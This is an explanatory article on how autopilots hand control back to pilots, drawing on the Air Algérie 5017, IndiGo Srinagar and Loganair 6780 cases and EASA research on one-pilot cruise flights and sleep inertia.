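The autopilot stayed on for 22 seconds after the stall began, still holding the nose up. The angle of attack rose from 9 degrees at the start of the descent to 25 degrees when the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was also trimmed nose-up and both engines were almost at idle. According to the final report, quoted in Beneyto's forum post *Accident Study*, the autopilot's commands could "mask or delay" the nose drop that normally occurs in a stall and would have been the last clear sign of it. The commands also meant that the crew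 would have to push the nose down harder and for longer to recover.

Before the autopilot went off, the only sign of a reaction from the crew was some movement of the throttles. They may have noticed the fluctuating engine readings but not the speed. In its update, the BEA could not establish whether the pilots disconnected the autopilot or it disconnected by itself. The pilots then steered against a roll to the left and mostly pulled back on the controls, when they needed to push forward to lower the nose. The aircraft rolled to 140 degrees, pitched 80 degrees nose-down and hit the ground about a minute and a half after the autopilot went off.

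In a 2002 bulletin that FlightGlobal quotes, Boeing warned operators that an MD-80 without enough thrust to hold its altitude could slow enough to trigger the stall warning before the autopilot disconnected. Boeing did not say in the bulletin that the autopilot might keep raising the nose after the stall warning.

The investigators recommended that Boeing study an autopilot that would disconnect itself as the aircraft approached a stall. On this flight, such a system would have handed over control abruptly, leaving the pilots only seconds to respond. But the aircraft would have been at a much lower angle of attack with less nose-up trim, so a late or clumsy response would have had a better chance of working.

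### Two crews who noticed the same fault

At least two earlier crews flying the same aircraft type lost speed in much the same way and recovered. According to the BEA, ice crystals blocked the sensors of both engines on a Spirit Airlines flight at 33,000 feet in June 2002. The crew noticed the falling speed and the first signs of a stall, disconnected the autopilot and descended. On 8 June 2014, less than seven weeks before the accident, another Swiftair crew noticed their MD-83 slowing down at the same altitude. They descended and switched on the anti-icing system before the aircraft came close to a stall, and continued their flight.

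Neither crew needed an early alarm, so a pilot who looks at the airspeed in time can deal with this fault by descending, without working out which sensor has frozen. But both events happened in daylight and outside cloud, and nothing suggests that either crew was also avoiding a storm and struggling with the radio. The events also don't show how often crews notice in time, because a crew that corrects the speed early may never report it.

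On 28 September 2026, a Paris court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and fined it the maximum of €225,000, finding that negligence in crew training had definitely contributed to the accident, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026) reported that Swiftair maintained it had followed safety regulations.

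### Two refusals on the way to Srinagar

On 21 May 2025, the IndiGo crew were flying an Airbus A321neo with more than 220 people on board from Delhi to Srinagar, at 36,000 feet, when they saw bad weather ahead near Pathankot. They asked Northern Control, which the Indian Air Force runs, for permission to turn left towards the border with Pakistan, but the controllers refused. The crew then asked to enter Pakistani airspace, and controllers in Lahore also refused.

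India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), described this sequence in a statement two days later, which The Wire's *As Plane to Srinagar Faced Storm Mid-Air* (2025) quotes at length. India and Pakistan had closed their airspace to each other's airlines in April, as StratNews Global's *IndiGo Flight Denied Diversion Despite Severe Weather Conditions* explains. The Indian Air Force replied that its controllers had complied with a Pakistani notice banning Indian aircraft, and that airlines routinely accounted for the ban when planning routes. It said the controllers had also given the crew the radio frequencies for Lahore and guided the aircraft to Srinagar after the second refusal.

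The crew also tried to turn back, but by then they were close to the storm cloud and decided to go through it. They kept the same heading because it was the shortest way out towards Srinagar.

Nobody has published how long all this took. One passenger said that the pilot announced turbulence and that the aircraft began to shake violently two or three minutes later. At 480 knots, the speed in the earlier example, an aircraft covers 16 to 24 nautical miles in that time. An immediate 30-degree turn at the announcement would have moved it only about 7 to 11 nautical miles sideways, well short of the FAA's 20 miles. A U-turn at a bank of 25 degrees would have taken almost three minutes and moved it 14 nautical miles to one side. A left U-turn would have taken it towards the closed border.

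Permission to deviate would therefore have been most useful several minutes before the announcement. The aircraft also got closer to the storm while the crew made their radio calls.

In August 2025, a minister told the upper house of India's parliament that the DGCA had found the probable cause to be severe weather together with "non-timely action in re-routing the aircraft", according to The Week's *Severe weather non-timely action in re-routing plane probable causes for IndiGo incident*. This wording does not identify who acted too late. The crew may have waited too long to ask for a new route, as pilots often do when they can see a storm but hope to get past it. The controllers may also have taken too long, or left the crew with no useful alternative.

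The refusals do not fully explain the delay. The airspace ban was weeks old, so the crew could have expected a refusal from Lahore and looked for a way around the storm on the Indian side. It isn't known whether the weather allowed such a route. The DGCA does not appear to have published a full report as of early December 2026.

### Flying the A321 by hand through hail

Inside the cloud, the aircraft met hail and severe turbulence. According to the DGCA, warnings appeared for a fault in the angle-of-attack readings, the loss of flight protections and an unreliable backup speed display. Updraughts and downdraughts made the speed vary widely and caused the autopilot to disconnect. The crew then got repeated stall warnings and warnings that the aircraft was exceeding its maximum speed. They flew by hand until they were out of the hail.

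The stall and overspeed warnings called for opposite responses, because lowering the nose adds speed and raising it brings the aircraft closer to a stall. In strong gusts, a pilot who reacts fully to each warning could make the next one worse. Some of the warnings may have been false, since the systems that trigger them were reporting faults. The FAA's advice to hold a steady attitude and let the altitude vary partly avoids this overcorrection, but the DGCA's statement does not describe how the crew handled the aircraft.

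At one point the aircraft was descending at 8,500 feet per minute. At that rate, it would have dropped from 36,000 feet to 15,000 feet, about the height of the mountains on the way to Srinagar, in about two and a half minutes, and to sea level in just over four. Kashmir Life's *Delhi-Srinagar Indigo Flight Hit by Hailstorm* reports that the crew declared an emergency and landed in Srinagar at 6:30 pm. Nobody was hurt, but the hail had torn open the radome, the nose cone that covers the weather radar.

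IndiGo at first described the event as a sudden hailstorm during the descent, according to AeroInside's *Indigo A21N at Srinagar on May 21st 2025, hail strike* (2025). The DGCA's more detailed account puts the encounter in cruise, after the crew had twice asked to avoid the weather, though the hail itself may still have surprised them.

### How the two handovers differed

For more than five minutes, the Air Algérie crew could have solved their problem by descending. They had plenty of altitude and needed nobody's help to fly the aircraft, but no clear signal drew their attention to the speed until the last few seconds. The IndiGo crew had a clear signal and acted on it, but they needed permission to turn left and had few other options when they didn't get it.

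The two crews also had different expectations when the autopilot disconnected. The IndiGo pilots had decided to enter the cloud and had warned the passengers. They had good reason to expect rough air and possibly manual flying, so their understanding of the situation probably fitted much of what followed. The Air Algérie pilots had reported a routine weather detour about a minute before the disconnection. Even if they had realised in that minute that something was wrong, they had little time to revise their belief that they were in normal cruise.

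The condition of the aircraft could explain the IndiGo flight's survival at least as much as the crew's expectation of the handover. The MD-83 was already stalled, with its nose trimmed up and its engines almost idle. The A321 gave its crew conflicting warnings in violent air, but the DGCA's account does not indicate that it had stalled or lost engine power. Air France 447 crashed even though its crew had also expected turbulence and warned the cabin.

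One safe landing is also weak evidence of how likely crews are to lose control. If half of all crews would lose control in the same cloud, a safe landing would still be as likely as a crash. The outcome shows that a crew can survive an autopilot disconnection in a storm with no alert immediately before it, but it can't show that flying into the storm was a reasonable risk or that two or three more minutes of preparation would have improved the manual flying.

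Live from Lounge's *Hail, High Speed, and a Harrowing Descent* reported that the DGCA was reviewing the IndiGo flight's data and cockpit voice recordings. If both are complete, they should show how far from the storm the crew first asked to turn, whether they agreed beforehand what to do if the autopilot disconnected, and how soon after it disconnected they had the aircraft under stable control.

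## Two proposals that would change the handover

Current rules let an autopilot disconnect first and sound the alarm afterwards. In 2013 a group of pilots and human-factors researchers proposed reversing the order, so that the autopilot would keep flying until a pilot had accepted control. This would give pilots more time before a handover. More recently, aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, which would leave fewer pilots ready to take over.

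### An alert before the disconnection

Eric Geiselman, Christopher Johnson, David Buck and Timothy Patrick described their idea in two articles in the magazine Ergonomics in Design. They had studied Air France 447 and the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. In a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), Geiselman compares a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up their hands and blurting "Your plane!" to the copilot.

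When one pilot hands over to another, the first normally tells the second to take control and keeps flying until the second says "I have control". Geiselman and colleagues wanted autopilots to follow the same protocol, warning the pilots first and disconnecting only after one of them had acknowledged taking over. According to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*, they believed manufacturers could do this affordably with existing technology.

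Any fixed countdown of a few seconds is too short for the slowest people. An autopilot that waits for an acknowledgement gives a slow pilot more time, provided it can keep flying safely. It could also warn the pilot that something is wrong before the pilot must act, as two-stage alerts in cars do.

### What the autopilot would have to sense and do

The system would first have to detect that a disconnection was coming. This is easiest when the aircraft is drifting towards a limit and its sensors still work. On the Colgan flight, the speed fell during the approach until the stick shaker went off and the autopilot disconnected. The captain then pulled the nose up. A system that tracked the speed could have alerted the crew before the stick shaker went off.

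The autopilot would then have to keep the aircraft stable during the delay, which is hard if it is disconnecting because sensors have failed. On Air France 447, the airspeed data gave at most a second and a half of notice. An autopilot that kept trying to hold a chosen speed using false readings could itself have endangered the aircraft.

The aircraft could still measure its pitch and bank, because the gyroscopes and accelerometers used for this don't depend on the Pitot probes. A simpler backup mode could have held the wings level and the nose at its cruise angle, with a fixed thrust setting that suited the altitude. It could also have corrected the 8.4-degree roll that set off the pilot's large sideways inputs. In the BEA's simulation, the pitch hardly changed for about 50 seconds with nobody touching the stick, which suggests that such a mode could have lasted long enough for an orderly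 handover.

A backup mode of this kind needs reliable attitude data, so it couldn't fly the aircraft safely if the attitude sensors had failed too. It also needs the computers to recognise which data are false. On Air Algérie 5017, ice blocked sensors on both engines, and nothing in the accounts of the accident suggests that the autopilot detected a fault it could have warned the crew about.

That flight also shows the danger of waiting too long. The autopilot stayed on for 22 seconds after the stall began and kept holding the nose up. If it had also had to wait for a confused crew to acknowledge a message, it might have stayed on even longer. A safe design would need a time limit and a rule for what to do when it ran out. Pilots would also need to be able to disconnect the autopilot instantly, without going through the protocol.

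In turbulence as severe as the IndiGo flight flew through, there may be no good time limit. If gusts are too strong for the autopilot, a few more seconds of automatic flight could leave the pilot with a worse speed or attitude to recover from.

A pilot can acknowledge the warning and take over without understanding the situation. The pilot flying on Air France 447 announced that he had the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected. Under the Geiselman design, those words or a button press might have ended the warning within a second or two. The system would help more if it displayed a target pitch and thrust and kept flying for a few seconds after the acknowledgement, so the pilot could compare the instruments with the target before moving the stick.

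### Loganair 6780, where the autopilot never let go

The crew of Loganair Flight 6780 had the opposite problem. They flew as if the autopilot had disconnected when it was still on. On 15 December 2014 their Saab 2000, a twin-engined turboprop, was approaching Sumburgh in Shetland with 33 people on board. The captain broke off the approach at 2,000 feet because the radar showed a heavy thunderstorm. As the aircraft turned south, lightning struck its nose. The captain stopped in the middle of a radio call, took the controls and began to pull up.

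The autopilot was set to hold 2,000 feet. When the aircraft climbed above that, the autopilot trimmed the nose down to bring it back, so the captain had to pull with about 24 pounds of force. The controls felt wrong to him, and he may have concluded that the lightning had damaged them. The copilot pulled too, and also thought the aircraft was not responding properly. She tried the emergency trim switch at his request, but it had no effect because the trim system had not failed.

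The pilots and the autopilot worked against each other for two and a half minutes. The aircraft reached 4,000 feet, where the captain was holding the column fully back with 80 pounds of force. By then the trim was overpowering the column, and the nose dropped. According to the AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO*, a summary of the case by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the nose went 19 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed by 80 knots. It descended at up to 9,500 feet per minute and came within 1,100 feet of the sea. At that rate, it would have covered the remaining height in:

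1,100 ÷ (9,500 ÷ 60) ≈ 7 seconds.

A momentary fault in the air data disconnected the autopilot during the dive, which helped the pilots because their nose-up trim inputs then began to work. Without the fault, the autopilot would have stayed on until the nose was 17 degrees down, instead of about 10. The crew recovered and landed safely in Aberdeen.

The captain had reason to expect the autopilot to disconnect. He had flown 4,640 hours on the older Saab 340 but only 143 on the Saab 2000, and in a training exercise on the older type, a simulated lightning strike had knocked out a generator and disconnected the autopilot. In Landman's terms, he already had a frame for lightning, but it was wrong for this event.

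A two-way handover protocol might have corrected the captain. When he began to pull on the controls, the system could have announced that the autopilot was still flying and asked whether he wanted control. But the aircraft did display warnings, accompanied by chimes, that its trim was wrong, and he did not remember noticing them. He might have noticed a spoken message when he missed the chimes, or he might have missed that too.

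The handover would be more reliable if the autopilot disconnected when a pilot overpowered it. The AAIB surveyed 22 aircraft types for its *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) and found that only the Saab 2000 combined three features. A pilot could move the elevator against the autopilot without disconnecting it, the autopilot could trim against the pilot, and the main trim switches did not disconnect the autopilot. The AAIB asked European and American regulators to review autopilot designs for this danger. Near a storm, however, a pilot who grabs the controls in turbulence may disconnect an autopilot designed this way by accident.

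The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which represented the country that designed the aircraft, put more weight on the captain's actions. In comments attached to the AAIB's report, it noted that the aircraft had behaved as designed and that the captain had deviated from standard procedures, apparently because of stress. He could have ended the struggle by pressing the disconnect button, but he had no reason to press it if he believed the autopilot was already off.

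### One pilot awake in the cruise

The second proposal, "extended minimum-crew operations", would change who is available to take over. EASA's current rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. The proposal would let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rested, so airlines would need fewer pilots on long flights. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot for the whole flight.

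Airlines already use a limited version of this, called controlled rest. One pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and must then wait 20 minutes before taking control. The proposal would lengthen the rest period to between 120 and 150 minutes.

A research group led by NLR concluded in EASA's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) that nobody could currently show that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. A lone pilot would have no colleague to catch mistakes, could become drowsy, and could not leave the seat to use the toilet. If the pilot became ill, the available sensors would not detect it as reliably as a second pilot does. In an earlier simulation of subtle incapacitation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was unwell.

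Under the manufacturers' plans, a rest period could not begin if the crew expected weather that would interrupt it. While one pilot rested, the other could fly a routine or previously agreed detour, but would wake the colleague for anything more complicated. If the autopilot disconnected, the pilot on duty would have to take control immediately, while the colleague was still waking up.

The researchers therefore considered it essential that some autopilot function remain available after a system failure. The Geiselman design similarly requires an autopilot that can fly on reduced data until a person is ready to take over.

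### How long a woken pilot stays impaired

People think less well just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023), written for EASA's project, reviews 70 studies, 45 of which measured how long the effect lasts. In 36 of those 45, the impairment had gone within 35 minutes. Most studies of night-time naps found that it lasted between 2.5 and 30 minutes, and some studies of short daytime naps found none. The reviewers recommended that EASA use 35 minutes as the average duration, but their figures suggest that it is closer to an upper limit for most naps.

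Sleep inertia fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Some researchers describe this with an exponential curve:

share of the impairment left = e^(−*t* ÷ *τ*)

Here *t* is the time since waking, and *τ* is the time constant, the time in which about 63% of the impairment disappears. The table uses three published time constants from people who had slept through the night, so they are only a rough guide to naps.

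| What the researchers measured | Time constant | Left after 5 minutes | Left after 20 minutes | Left after 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 18 minutes | 76% | 33% | 14% |
| How alert people felt | 40 minutes | 88% | 61% | 42% |
| Adding numbers | 70 minutes | 93% | 75% | 61% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because other studies with similar sums found that the impairment was gone within about 30 minutes. Even in the first row, three quarters of the impairment remains after five minutes. How much that matters depends on the initial impairment, which ranges from almost none to severe.

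Bruck and Pisani (1999) woke people at night and had them make decisions in a simulated fire emergency. In the first three minutes, their performance was about half of their best. Most of the impairment had gone after 20 minutes, but they were still somewhat below their best at 30. Horne and Moseley (2011) woke sleep-deprived people in the early hours and had them carry out a military-style exercise. Eight of the ten failed. Lack of sleep and the time of night probably contributed, but a pilot on a long night flight could face both.

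A person woken from sleep can take control quickly but may then drive badly for several minutes. Wörle and colleagues let drivers fall asleep in a simulated self-driving car and woke them after 15 to 20 minutes. The drivers reacted about three seconds more slowly than when they had been awake, but all of them took control in time, even when the limit was 15 seconds instead of 60. They then kept to their lane badly for three to five minutes, straying by as much as 0.25 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for drunk drivers in an earlier study in the same simulator.

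People are also poor judges of their own sleep inertia. In 23 of 30 studies, how sleepy people felt did not match how well they performed. A pilot who feels fine five minutes after waking may still be impaired, so a lone pilot who asks "are you awake?" could get a misleading answer.

Sleep inertia is worse when people wake during the body's night, after lost sleep or from deep sleep, according to *Jet Lag, Sleep Timing, & Sleep Inertia* (Hilditch, 2024). But only six of the 12 studies in the review that looked for a link with deep sleep found one. Naps of 20 minutes or less cause little sleep inertia, but would leave most of a rest period of two hours or more unused. Caffeine also helps, though in one military study caffeine gum took 6 to 12 minutes to work, which is too slow for a five-minute warning.

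Almost all of these experiments tested healthy volunteers in laboratories. In a review of sleep inertia in aviation, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon call it "hypothetical" to apply such findings to pilots' performance.

### An engine fire four minutes after waking

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a direct test with airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had only five, and each flew once. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. At half past six, the captain began to fly alone, and the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat.

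For three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The two woken pilots whose sleep recordings worked had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for 3.9 minutes when the fire began. The other two crews faced the same fire about an hour after the first officer woke as planned. The table gives the average time from the start of the fire.

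| Action | Woken about an hour earlier (2 crews) | Woken about 4 minutes earlier (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the engine fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 minute | 1.2 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The newly woken crews did the urgent steps almost as fast. The large gap in the last row comes mainly from one crew that took 11 minutes, and the researchers did not consider that step urgent. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs successfully, though with more effort.

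With so few crews, the results can't rule out a large effect of sleep inertia. The times are also for the whole crew, so an alert captain could make up for a slow colleague. Crews can follow a checklist for an engine fire, but near a storm they have to choose a route. The crews in the study did have to choose another airport, but the sample was too small for the researchers to analyse those decisions.

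Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while they were flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They could not have coffee or food during the test, which probably made their fatigue worse. One captain suggested that a tired pilot who had been alone for hours might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up. Another had slowed down his work after the airport closed to give his colleague time to wake up.

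### Whether five minutes is enough for a sleeping pilot

Five minutes is enough to wake a pilot, get them into the seat and give them a simple task, such as reading out a checklist or watching the altitude. The evidence does not support relying on that pilot to fly by hand in a storm or to choose a way around it. In another simulator experiment for EASA, the researchers barred woken pilots from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes. Most crews found the rule hard to follow, especially when the woken pilot was the captain, and some called a fixed waiting time unrealistic.

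An airliner at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles during a 15-minute wait, 160 in 20 minutes and 280 in 35 minutes. A lone pilot who wanted a colleague fully alert on reaching the storm would have to wake them that far from the storm, often before it was clear whether it would be in the way.

With only five minutes left, the lone pilot should usually turn first and wake the colleague afterwards. In the earlier example, taking two minutes to wake and brief the colleague before the turn would cut the sideways distance from about 19 nautical miles to 11. But if the pilot turns first, nobody checks the choice of direction. One pilot in EASA's experiments chose an unsuitable diversion airport while alone, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned.

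The woken pilot also has to catch up on what has happened. Several crews in the A320 test said it was hard to work together again after the rest period ended early, partly because the first officer had gone so long without following the flight. On Air France 447, the captain had been away for only about ten minutes and still could not work out what was happening. A short written summary of the weather, the aircraft's condition and recent radio calls could help, and the woken pilot could read it without interrupting the one who was flying.

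### What manufacturers, unions and EASA want

The manufacturers argue that cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, if new systems, procedures and training are added. The resting pilot would have more opportunity to sleep than today, though the researchers could not tell whether crews would be less tired overall. They also could not judge several of the proposed systems because the manufacturers had not given them details.

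After the report came out, Airbus said that for the foreseeable future there would be a "well-rested and competent human pilot in command", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. The statement does not specify how many pilots would be awake.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, called the report a "reality check" but warned that the motives for reducing crews had not gone away. The pilots' side said that science now supported its safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The research supports those concerns in part. It found that one-pilot cruise flights had not been shown to be as safe as two-pilot ones, which is a weaker finding than that they are dangerous, and the crew tests were too small to settle the matter.

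When the study ended in June 2025, EASA concluded that the idea needed better cockpit technology and more research before anyone could explore its feasibility. Its rulemaking task for one-pilot cruise flights aims for safety at least equal to today's, but the agency plans to focus first on a "smart cockpit" for two-pilot crews, which would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. EASA wants experience from normal two-pilot flights before it considers letting one pilot sleep.
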